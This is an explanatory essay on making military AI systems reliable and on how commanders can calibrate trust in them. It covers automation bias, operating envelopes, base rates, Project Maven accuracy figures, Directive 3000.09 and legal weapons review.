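# Making military AI reliable, and letting commanders know when to rely on it

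## The two things a commander needs from a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find things in sensor data, steer vehicles and advise the people who plan and fight. The AI is nearly always part of a larger system. For example, an image recogniser picks out objects in a drone's video for an analyst, and a language model answers a staff officer's questions using stored intelligence reports. The AI component is the learned part, such as the recogniser or the language model. The military system consists of that component and the sensors, ordinary software, weapons and people around it.

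A commander who has to act on a military AI system's output needs two things: the output should rarely be wrong, and the commander should be able to judge whether to rely on a particular output. Reliability would be enough if the system never failed, but every real system sometimes does. Designers therefore have to meet both needs, and making a system more reliable can make it harder for commanders to judge when to rely on it.

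### Where the AI sits and who answers for it

Finding objects in images has been the most common job for military AI. *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing that the US National Academies wrote for the Air Force, says that computer vision came to dominate applied AI largely because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and other agencies paid for decades of work on it. Military uses of computer vision include target recognition, face recognition and navigation. Engineers often added it to systems they had designed without it, and the study warns that the performance of such add-ons plateaus, however impressive it looks at first.

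The US Army is also interested in supply convoys in which soldiers ride in the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that this would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk, according to *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of trust for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On a US Air Force U-2 spy plane flight in December 2020, an algorithm ran the sensors and tactical navigation while a human pilot flew the aircraft. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper on future command for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, calls this the first known case of an AI controlling a military system.

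Militaries also use AI for decision support, where the system makes recommendations and people decide. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped to generate and rank targets, according to a commentary, War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems, for work from logistics to cyber operations. Less dramatic uses may matter as much. A British Army officer told Balis and O’Neill that one armoured brigade had shortened parts of its planning process tenfold by automating some of the staff's handling of intelligence.

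Several organisations handle a military AI system before it reaches a commander. One or more contractors build it. In the Maven case, one company trained the language model and another built the product around it. A programme office writes the test plan and sets the thresholds the system has to meet. Testers then carry out test and evaluation, which means gathering evidence about the system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF stands for Department of the Air Force) explains that the US Air Force has traditionally split this work in two. Developmental testers check the system against the technical specifications in the contract. Operational testers find out whether representative crews can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange. The system is then fielded,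 or released to units for operational use, where an operator works it and a commander decides whether to use it and answers for the result. Of all these people, the commander probably knows least about how the AI component behaved in testing.

### The terms, with one example

Suppose a brigade flies surveillance drones over a road network where the enemy moves rocket launchers among civilian trucks. An image recogniser labels each vehicle in the video as a launcher or a truck. The operator passes the label to the brigade commander, who decides whether to fire. This example is simpler than any real case, but it is enough to show how the terms differ.

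**Reliability** is the probability that a system does its stated task correctly under stated conditions. If a recogniser correctly labels 90 out of 100 vehicles in daylight and clear air at ranges under 3,000 metres, its reliability is 0.9 for that task in those conditions. We can't assume the same figure at dusk, or for another country's trucks, without new evidence. Balis and O'Neill cite in a footnote a 2021 press report about a US Air Force targeting AI with a supposed success rate of 90 per cent and an actual rate nearer 25 per cent. A system's **operating envelope** is the set of tasks, places, targets, weather and enemy actions for which people have specified and tested it.

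**Robustness** is how well performance holds when conditions change, as when dust gets on the lens, or when an enemy interferes, as by using a canvas cover to make a launcher look like a truck. A recogniser can be very reliable on last month's video without being at all robust, and in war the enemy has a motive to discover this weakness before the brigade does.

**Trustworthiness** is a property of a system that merits reliance for a given task in given conditions. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon, breaks it into three parts, and the National Academies recommend his framework to the Air Force. First, the system dependably does well what its designers intend when it is used correctly. Second, it dependably does nothing undesirable when it is used correctly. Third, the people who are supposed to work with it will dependably use it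 correctly. On Tate's definition, the system therefore has a defect if ordinary, trained operators keep reading the recogniser's "launcher" label as permission to fire, even if the label is usually right.

**Trust** is a person's expectation that the system will perform. Trust between people usually includes a belief in the other's goodwill, so some writers think the word does not suit machines. Balis and O'Neill still use it, but require only a positive expectation of the system's behaviour. Konaev and colleagues define it similarly, as confidence in the system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks.

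**Reliance** means acting on the output. The commander may doubt a label but fire anyway because there is no time to look again, or she may trust it fully but hold fire because her orders require a second source. The distinction between trust and reliance matters when reading research, because some researchers measure trust with questionnaires, some by recording brain activity, and some by watching whether people follow the machine's advice. Strictly speaking, the last method measures reliance.

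A commander's trust is **calibrated** when it matches the system's reliability in each situation. She expects a label to be probably right at noon but knows it may well be wrong in haze. If her trust stays at the system's average reliability of 90 per cent all day, it is too low at noon and too high in haze.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Konaev and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of omission, the recogniser misses a launcher and nobody notices because no alert appeared. In an error of commission, it labels a truck as a launcher and the commander fires, although the video clearly showed a driver unloading crates. The opposite problem is too little trust in a capable system, which they call a trust gap.

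### Accepting and overriding

The brigade commander has to decide how much to doubt the recogniser, which in this example labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly. Because there are only two possible labels, overriding the recogniser corrects a label that was wrong and introduces an error if the label was right.

| What the commander does | Wrong labels corrected (of 10) | Right labels overridden (of 90) | Right decisions (of 100) |
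|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 20 labels at random | 2 | 18 | 74 |
| Is suspicious of everything, and catches half the errors | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| Catches half the errors and seldom overrides a good label | 5 | 2 | 93 |

The commander who scores 86 would have done better to accept every label, because the recogniser alone scores 90. She catches half of its mistakes and will probably remember each catch as proof that her vigilance helps. But she fails the National Academies' basic measure of success, which is that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

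The general rule is short. Let *p* be the system's reliability, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the commander overrides and *f* the share of right outputs that she overrides. Her share of right decisions is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

which exceeds *p* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a reliability of 0.9 the threshold is 9: she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one. The suspicious commander overrides 50 per cent of the wrong labels and 10 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of 5, and loses by it. The one who reaches 93 overrides 50 per cent and about 2 per cent, a ratio of 22.5. They catch the same number of errors. All of the difference lies in how much good advice they throw away.

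To tell good advice from bad, a commander needs some sign of when the advice is likely to be wrong. Suppose that 70 of the 100 vehicles appear in clear air, where the recogniser makes 3 errors, and 30 in haze, where it makes 7. A commander who knows this can focus on the labels most likely to be wrong, even if she is no better at spotting errors than her suspicious colleague. She can accept all 70 clear-air labels and send a second drone to look at the other 30 vehicles. If the second look corrects 5 of the 7 errors and wrongly overturns 2 of the 23 good labels, she ends up with 93 correct labels.

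These scores count every mistake equally, but in war some mistakes are worse than others. If each of the nine needless overrides let a launcher go for the moment, and each of the five corrections spared a truck driven by a civilian, many commanders would reasonably prefer a score of 86 to one of 90. The scores can't determine how cautious to be, but they do show how much caution lowers accuracy, which commanders would otherwise have to guess.

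### The dilemma

Suppose the engineers improve the recogniser until it is right 99 times in 100. The threshold rises from 9 to 99. The careful commander, if she is only as good at spotting errors as before, would now get about 97 right, two fewer than if she never overruled the machine. Based on these scores she should check less, and she probably will. She then gets out of practice, and nobody is looking for the one remaining error when it comes.

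Making errors rarer gives people less reason to check for them. The example suggests that much complacency is a sensible response to a good machine, though it is sometimes a weakness of character or training. Konaev and colleagues review research that supports this, in which skilled pilots and air traffic controllers who are used to highly reliable automation are worse at detecting malfunctions when the automation is in charge than when they control things by hand.

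A frank warning about a system's limits can also lead people to ignore a system that would have helped them. Konaev and colleagues report that users tend to begin with high expectations and, when they see an error, rate the system lower than it deserves, especially if the error comes early. Balis and O'Neill give the example of NASA, which made little use of its early Mars rovers' autonomy. Because it feared the consequences of a failure, it kept large teams of engineers to manage the rovers' movements in detail. Neither case directly tests the effect of warnings, since the users had seen errors for themselves and the engineers were acting on their own fears. But a briefing could have the same effect. If the brigade is told only that one label in ten is wrong, the likely result is the commander who scores 86.

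If the brigade is told that seven in ten of the system's errors occur in haze, it can reach 93. Being specific about when the system errs therefore partly resolves the dilemma. But someone has to know where the errors occur, and the enemy can change that. An enemy who learns that the brigade double-checks only in haze will move his disguised launchers in clear air.

Checking also takes time. Clark and McLemore (2019), writing as serving US naval officers in *The Devil You Know*, distinguish "restrained" AI, which runs slowly enough for people to follow its actions, from "unrestrained" AI, which may act too fast for that. A carrier group's commander might unrestrain the ships' close defences in a crisis, knowingly accepting a greater risk of hitting friendly aircraft, and restrain them again when tension falls. An opponent whose AI is unrestrained can make restraint dangerous, which puts pressure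 on everyone to give up human checks. The worry about speed has since moved from air defence to the choice of targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised it at a hearing in Washington in September. War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that Western forces can't target at machine speed and keep their present standard of human oversight, so they will have to redesign that oversight.

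### What trust rests on

People who want commanders to trust military AI, and to trust it by the right amount, disagree about where such trust comes from. On one view it comes mainly from demonstrated performance. Build a system that works, show that it works, and trust will follow. Konaev and colleagues find that American defence research leans this way. They searched the Pentagon's research budget for 2020 and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy and in 11 of 287 related to AI, while money went to robustness, security and explanation, features that engineers can "build into" a machine. (A word count is a rough instrument, and they say themselves that many of the other programmes bear on trust under another name.)

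Evidence from two studies supports the engineers and suggests that people care first about whether a system works. In one simulated military exercise, people worked with a robotic mule that accompanied an infantry squad. Their trust fell when the mule made errors, and displays that made its workings more transparent did not reduce the drop. In a separate study with a reconnaissance robot, explanations made no significant difference to trust as long as the robot was capable and reliable.

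Konaev and colleagues nevertheless judge such engineering necessary but insufficient, because much of what affects trust has nothing to do with the machine. They distinguish three kinds of trust. *Dispositional* trust is the trust a person starts with, and it varies with age, personality and culture. In a survey of 18,000 adults, 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. *Situational* trust depends on the moment, and people under stress or doing several things at once tend to trust machines too much. *Learned* trust comes from experience, including training. An advocate of the performance view could reply that all this describes how people feel, and that good training should replace disposition with evidence. That seems right but incomplete, because officers in a coalition headquarters bring different dispositions to the same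 screen, and they come under stress just when a second look is most useful. Learned trust can also be misplaced. The National Academies expect that success in low-risk tasks will give users more confidence in high-risk ones. That is plausible, but such success is weak evidence about how the system will perform in high-risk tasks unless the two kinds of task are similar in the ways that matter to the AI component.

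Balis and O’Neill take the broader view furthest. In their account trust depends on five "trust points":

- *deployment*: whether society, the armed forces and the individual accept the use of AI for this purpose at all;
- *data*: whether the inputs are sound, including against an enemy who plants false ones;
- *process*: how the system handles the data, and how the people around it work;
- *output*: whether commanders can believe the result enough to act on it;
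- *organisation*: whether headquarters, command structures and careers suit the use of AI.

They consider the last the hardest and arguably the most important. They also say that the five multiply, so if trust at any one point is zero, overall trust is zero. There is no scale for measuring any of the five, so only the zero case has a clear meaning, but that case is realistic. A brigade that believes the enemy has corrupted its video feed will ignore the recogniser, no matter how well the recogniser scored in tests.

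Clark and McLemore's best illustration is about parachutes rather than AI. When the French Army brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. One safe landing is very little evidence about a failure rate, but the rule gave the supervisor a stronger interest in getting the packing right, and the soldiers could see that. The story rests on a single interview with a retired French colonel. Clark and McLemore want accountability to have a similar effect for AI. They argue that trained military operators, not vendors, should decide which tasks a system is fit for. After a mishap, investigators should ask whether this was the right AI for the job, whether people used it correctly, and whether it did something unexpected. This gives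 a named person a reason to care about reliability beforehand, but it does not help a commander at the moment she has to decide about one vehicle.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a commander can rarely observe performance for herself and has to rely on other people for evidence of it. Armed forces fight seldom, as Balis and O'Neill point out, and often can't trace an outcome back to one decision, whereas a trading firm learns within moments whether its algorithm was right. American aircrews accept new aircraft and software on the word of the Air Force's testers. According to the National Academies, the testers have earned that trust over 70 years but, as of 2023, had not built up comparable procedures or a comparable record for AI. Trust ought to follow performance, but most commanders learn about performance through institutions, so the institutional view matters more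 in practice than engineers tend to allow. The danger, which Balis and O'Neill treat rather lightly, is that commanders may trust an output nobody has tested because of an institution's good name.

Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* both relay a CNN report based on four unnamed sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked harder at the report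 and discovered how the analyst had produced it. Until then, they had no reason to consider how much to trust an AI component, because they did not know there was one. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

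## Deciding what the system will be relied on to do

As far as press reports show, nobody had set a requirement for the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. An analyst simply asked it a question. When a programme office buys a system, someone has to write down what commanders will rely on it to do, preferably before engineers build anything. A requirement like "The system shall be trustworthy" is too vague to use, because no test result could contradict it.

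### A claim that a test could refute

For the brigade's vehicle recogniser, a usable claim might read like this:

> In daylight, in clear air or light haze, at ranges under 3,000 metres over this region's farmland, the recogniser flags at least 90 per cent of rocket launchers, with or without canvas covers, and no more than 5 per cent of other vehicles. An analyst looks at every flagged vehicle before anyone reports it to the commander. Working this way, analysts find more launchers per hour than by watching the video unaided, and send the commander no more false reports.

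The claim names the task, the conditions in which the system will operate, the tolerable rate for each kind of error, the human's role and the alternative the system must outperform. If the programme office leaves one of these out, someone else will decide it later, probably the contractor, and probably in a way that favours the system. For example, a contractor who can choose the test conditions will probably test in clear weather and full daylight.

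The requirement has to state both error rates because engineers can trade one for the other. A recogniser gives each vehicle a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it catch more launchers but also flag more milk lorries. If the requirement covers only the launchers found, a system can meet it by flagging every vehicle on the road.

Naming the task matters most for general-purpose models, since a language model will attempt almost anything a user types. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, argues for accrediting models for specific uses instead of giving them one general seal of approval. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, makes a similar move. He would replace the question "Can an AI be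 trustworthy?" with the question whether anyone can prove that this system, in this context, does its task in a way that meets legal obligations. (Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, so he has an interest in the answer being more testing. The reformulation is still a good one.)

### How wide to draw the envelope

The claim above is narrow. If testers divide the world into three kinds of light, four of weather, four of terrain, three bands of range and three kinds of enemy deception (none, canvas covers or decoys), there are 432 combinations, and the claim covers only four of them. Testers can examine four combinations thoroughly, but if they tried to cover all 432, they would have only a few trials for most and none for some.

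Testers of any weapon see only a fraction of the conditions it could face, and they generalise from those. Davidovic and Regan argue in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that testers can generalise with much less confidence about AI-enabled weapons, which do more complex tasks in less predictable surroundings. A recogniser may work well in one region and badly in another for reasons nobody anticipated.

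A broad envelope also tempts people to report an average. Suppose 80 per cent of the test images show desert, where the recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent show forest, where it is right half the time. It scores 86 per cent overall and meets a requirement of 85 per cent, but a commander fighting in a forest would find it wrong half the time. A programme office can prevent this by setting a minimum for each condition as well as an average. It then needs enough evidence in each condition to check the minimum, and the need for that evidence is why the broad envelope was expensive.

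The enemy won't stay within a narrow envelope. When the launchers move into the woods, the brigade can switch the recogniser off or keep using it with no evidence that it works there. In a war, I expect most units would keep using it. They may not notice that they have left the envelope, because, as Davidovic and Regan point out, operators can find it hard to tell when a system is outside the conditions it was trained on. So the boundaries should be things that the crew or the system can observe. A clock and a satellite fix will show that a drone has flown past its permitted time or area, but no instrument on board will show that local farmers have bought an unfamiliar make of truck.

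Davidovic and Regan favour a gradual release, in which a force certifies some functions for use while testers keep working on those that need more evidence. They also want "modular" retesting, with rules set in advance for which tests to repeat after which changes in place, use or training data. Units get fewer functions at first, and someone has to resist pressure to treat the remaining tests as a formality. This approach still seems the best option, provided the programme starts with the places where the unit expects to fight rather than those for which data happens to be available.

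### What an alert is worth

Even inside its envelope, a component with fixed error rates can deserve much more trust in one place than in another. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other objects. Targets might make up 2 per cent of the objects it scans in a quiet province and 30 per cent around an enemy base.

| Of 1,000 objects | Quiet province | Enemy base |
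|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 20 | 300 |
| Targets flagged | 18 | 270 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 49 | 35 |
| Alerts in total | 67 | 305 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | **27%** | **89%** |
| Targets missed | 2 | 30 |
| Objects handled correctly | 949 | 935 |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the quiet province there are so many harmless objects that 5 per cent of them outnumber the targets. If *d* is the share of targets the detector finds, *a* the share of other objects it wrongly flags and *b* the base rate (the share of all objects that are targets), then the share of alerts that are right is

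*db* / (*db* + *a*(1 − *b*)).

A commander may find odds easier to work with. An alert from this detector multiplies the odds that an object is a target by *d*/*a*, which is 18. In the quiet province, an alert raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49, so the object is still probably not a target. Around the base, it raises them from 3 to 7 to 54 to 7. An alert is more likely right than wrong only where more than one object in 19 is a target.

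The bottom row of the table shows why a single accuracy figure makes a poor requirement. The detector is slightly more accurate in the quiet province, even though nearly three in four of its alerts there are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate there than this one, at 98 per cent.

Testers can mislead themselves in the same way. If they put equal numbers of targets and other vehicles on the range, because they want to study targets, 95 per cent of the alerts will be right, but the figure will be much lower in the quiet province. To get nine alerts in ten right there, engineers would have to cut the wrongly flagged objects from 49 to 2 while still finding 18 targets. These figures assume that the two error rates are the same in both places, which may not be true because the quiet province has its own kinds of truck.

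Whether 27 per cent is good enough depends on what the human does with the alert. An analyst who checks every alert looks at only 67 objects instead of 1,000 and can still find 18 of the 20 targets, but may get used to dismissing alerts because most are false. If a weapon fired on each alert, 49 of its 67 shots would be at the wrong object. The requirement therefore has to specify the human role along with the error rates, and a programme that later changes the role needs a new requirement.

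American policy on that role is changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two accounts can both be true, but neither establishes how long the human has to review each decision. According to War on the Rocks, intelligence officials have committed to a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with the Maven system. If a cell of 20 people split that work, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

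### The human baseline

A system that is right 85 per cent of the time is worth buying if trained people are right 70 per cent of the time, but not if they are right 95 per cent of the time. Davidovic and Regan therefore want testers to compare an AI-enabled weapon with the human or non-AI alternatives for the same function, in each environment where it might be used.

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. In tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts did so 84 per cent of the time. Commentators still quote these figures in 2026, and they trace back to a Bloomberg report of late February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduced the report's opening on 29 February,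 and *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* summarised the figures. The opening describes an exercise in the summer of 2020, in which a program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures and prompted soldiers to confirm it before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The report's date is therefore only the latest possible date for the tests, and some of the data may be older.

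The comparison measured how well the program and the analysts each recognised objects, not how well the whole Maven Smart System performed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that "Maven" is a programme with several parts, and that the Smart System is a software platform that takes in the recognisers' detections along with many other feeds. The two percentages also don't show how often either side flagged something harmless, how long the analysts took, or how well analysts did with the program's help. A commander would most like to know the last of these, since people and the program work together in practice.

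An older, higher accuracy figure for Maven is probably less informative. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reported that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. That figure covered video from one type of drone in one region, so the later figure of 60 per cent doesn't show that Maven got worse. The 2024 summary adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere, a real example of why a system's operating envelope matters.

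War on the Rocks says that no public figure newer than the 60 per cent exists, and that the Pentagon has no independent means of measuring whether the gap has narrowed. Accounts from 2026 cover speed and staffing instead. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 the 18th Airborne Corps used the Smart System to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS adds that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since. It may well have, but a commander can't learn from speed and staffing how often a label is right, and we don't know the current figure.

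Even if the program's 60 per cent and the analysts' 84 per cent are accurate, they don't show that the corps should have preferred its analysts. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Suppose that analysts have time for only 200 objects out of 1,000. At 84 per cent accuracy they identify 168 correctly and 32 wrongly, and nobody looks at the other 800. A program that looks at all 1,000 identifies 600 correctly and 400 wrongly. That may be an excellent result for a first search, but it would be appalling for a list of targets. The alternative in the requirement has to be what would really happen without the system, which is often that nobody looks.

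A fair comparison also counts the work people do beforehand to improve the AI's results. In a US Air Force experiment on battle planning, 97 per cent of one AI tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". Breaking Defense (2026) explains that the tool's developers had first cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives in the briefing package. Human planners often became overwhelmed and forgot things that the best AIs retained. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes less impressive plans, in which the AI overlooked factors such as cloud when it matched weapons with infrared sensors to targets. If staff will have no time to clean up the data in war, the test should use data that hasn't been cleaned up.

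### Whose definition of trustworthy

Different professions would choose these numbers differently. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) describes what each would spend money on. Engineers want technical assurance, above all resistance to poisoned data and other tampering, so they would fund laboratory tests, verification tools and secure infrastructure for developing models. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, expects the resulting systems to be elegant and secure but brittle, and thinks they may never reach the field. Lawyers and compliance officials want explanations, some form of human control and systems that work with those of allies. Plummer thinks this mostly ensures that someone can be blamed. Operators want equipment that is easy to use and survives the battlefield, so they would fund good interfaces, repeated field trials and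 large amounts of data for their own missions.

He wants the operators' definition to decide. He argues that Congress should make an operator trust assessment a formal milestone, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer should have the power to hold a programme back until operators show confidence in it. His case is strong. Operators stake their lives on the system, and if they don't trust it they won't use it, which wastes the engineers' work. He recalls radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. He also observes that when aims conflict, the Pentagon tends to favour whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a review.

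But an operator's willingness to use a system is weak evidence that the system is right. Much of the research on automation bias concerns willing users. Operators notice false alarms when they check them, but they rarely learn about a launcher the system failed to flag. They can also miss rare failures. If a system goes badly wrong once in 200 uses, a crew that uses it 100 times in an exercise has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. Making operators' confidence a condition for moving ahead also gives contractors a reason to produce that confidence. War on the Rocks warns that language models already invite too much deference because they give fluent recommendations and precise coordinates.

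Plummer argues that operator trust need not rest on "vibes". He proposes asking whether the system performs when communications are poor, whether it reduces mental load, whether a unit can connect it to other systems without engineering training, and whether it fails gracefully. These are good questions, but they are about the system, so testers can answer them by measurement. None of them covers how often the output is wrong. Plummer also says that officials should weigh the trust assessment against other criteria, such as operational testing, which is hard to reconcile with calling it the decisive standard.

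I would give operators a veto and a large part in writing the requirement, because they know where they expect to fight, how much time they will have and which errors they could tolerate. If they refuse to use the system after proper training, it has failed, but someone still has to count its errors even if they love it.

There is a better defence of the lawyers than the one Plummer gives. Davidovic and Regan use Heather Roff and David Danks's distinction between trust based on predictability and trust based on values. A recogniser that flags every ambulance as a target is predictable, and users who seldom met an ambulance might even like it. The test will include ambulances only if someone, such as a lawyer, asks which objects the system must never treat as targets.

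### What Directive 3000.09 requires

U.S. policy already sets part of the requirement for American weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has chosen. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the earlier edition.

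Testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets several requirements. It must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request operator input. It must be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences. Its interface must make clear to trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do. The directive gives no numbers for "sufficient" or "appropriate", so a programme office still has to write a claim of the kind described above.

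Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. For example, an operator-supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles is exempt if it engages only objects, not people. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. In effect, the approval holds only within the operating envelope. What counts as a substantial change is a matter of judgement.

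The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. A program that only ranks targets for people to strike therefore appears to fall outside it, no matter how much the strike depends on the ranking. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring such programs under the directive, along with a lot of ordinary software.

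The directive may be revised. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, told the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but news coverage up to early December mentions no reissued version, so the January 2023 edition still appears to be in force. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about a rapid revision and asked him how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. A defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the current rules achieve, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies them to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions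 Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

### Testing as evidence for lawyers

The directive also requires a legal review before the Pentagon acquires or modifies such a weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes a similar duty on the states that have joined it. Lawyers have to consider whether forces can use the weapon within the law of war, including the rule of distinction, which requires forces to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

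The base-rate example shows why lawyers can sensibly approve or reject only a specific use of the detector, not the detector itself. In the quiet province, its 49 false alerts would waste some of an analyst's time if it were used to cue one, but would lead to 49 attacks on things that are not targets if it directed a weapon that fires on its own. Test results help a reviewer estimate what a given use would do, but they don't establish what error rate is tolerable, and the law of war doesn't specify a percentage.

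Callahan describes what such evidence might look like. For distinction, he imagines a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a kind driven by both civilians and irregular fighters, and he wants testers to try the system on thousands of similarly ambiguous cases. These tests are sensible, but he expects too much of them when he says they would validate the system's ability to tell civilians from fighters with an extremely high degree of confidence. If the trucks look identical, no system can tell them apart by appearance. The useful finding would be that the system flags the case as uncertain and passes it to a person with other sources.

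Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Callahan accepts that no simple accuracy score can capture this. He would give a planning system simulated problems and see whether it offers a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a non-violent method when there is a school nearby, and whether it advises against a strike when the harm would be excessive. The experts who write the test have to decide the right answers beforehand, so the score measures agreement with their judgment. The score is still useful because it can show that a system regularly ignores schools, but it can't establish that a particular future strike is proportionate. The commander will have to judge that on the facts of the day.

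Lawyers have traditionally received test results after the testers finish. Davidovic and Regan propose that lawyers and testers work in parallel, so that legal requirements go into the technical specification and a change that calls for new tests may also call for a new legal review. If the lawyers are concerned about ambulances, for example, it is much easier to include ambulances when the test images are first collected than to add them later.

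Time pressure makes a precise description of the use more valuable. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo on counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected version in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the September text says that lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. It also requires each service to use another's test results when its commanders face the same threat, and bars it from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. These rules are reasonable when the paperwork describes the use exactly. If the description is only "defence against drones", a result from an empty desert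 range could clear the same system for a city.

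## Building AI components that fail rarely and safely

Once a requirement sets how often an AI component may be wrong, engineers have to make its errors rarer and design the rest of the system so that those that remain do little harm. They can train the component on harder examples, add a second one that fails in different circumstances, have it give no answer in cases it would probably get wrong, or let a simpler mechanism override it. Each of these measures has a drawback that a commander would notice.

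### Why learned components fail differently

Engineers can run a hundred truck axles until they wear out, record how long each one lasted, and tell the motor pool when to replace them. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) contrast mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate.

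After training, an image recogniser is a fixed calculation, and it normally gives the same image the same label on the last day of a campaign as on the first. Its failures therefore depend on the images it receives rather than on wear. A thousand hours of reliable performance over farmland are weak evidence that it will work over a port. If every drone in a fleet carries the same recogniser, they will all misidentify the same truck in the same way.

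Engineers call a difference between the training data and the conditions of use *distribution shift*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the recogniser's internal numbers until its labels match the ones people gave thousands of example images. This doesn't control how it labels images unlike the examples. The recogniser still returns a label for them, often with a high score. Browne and Bailey give as examples fog and a move from desert to jungle (Project Maven's success rate, as the previous section noted, dropped outside deserts). They add that an AI model could reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technological maturity by passing a prototype demonstration in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

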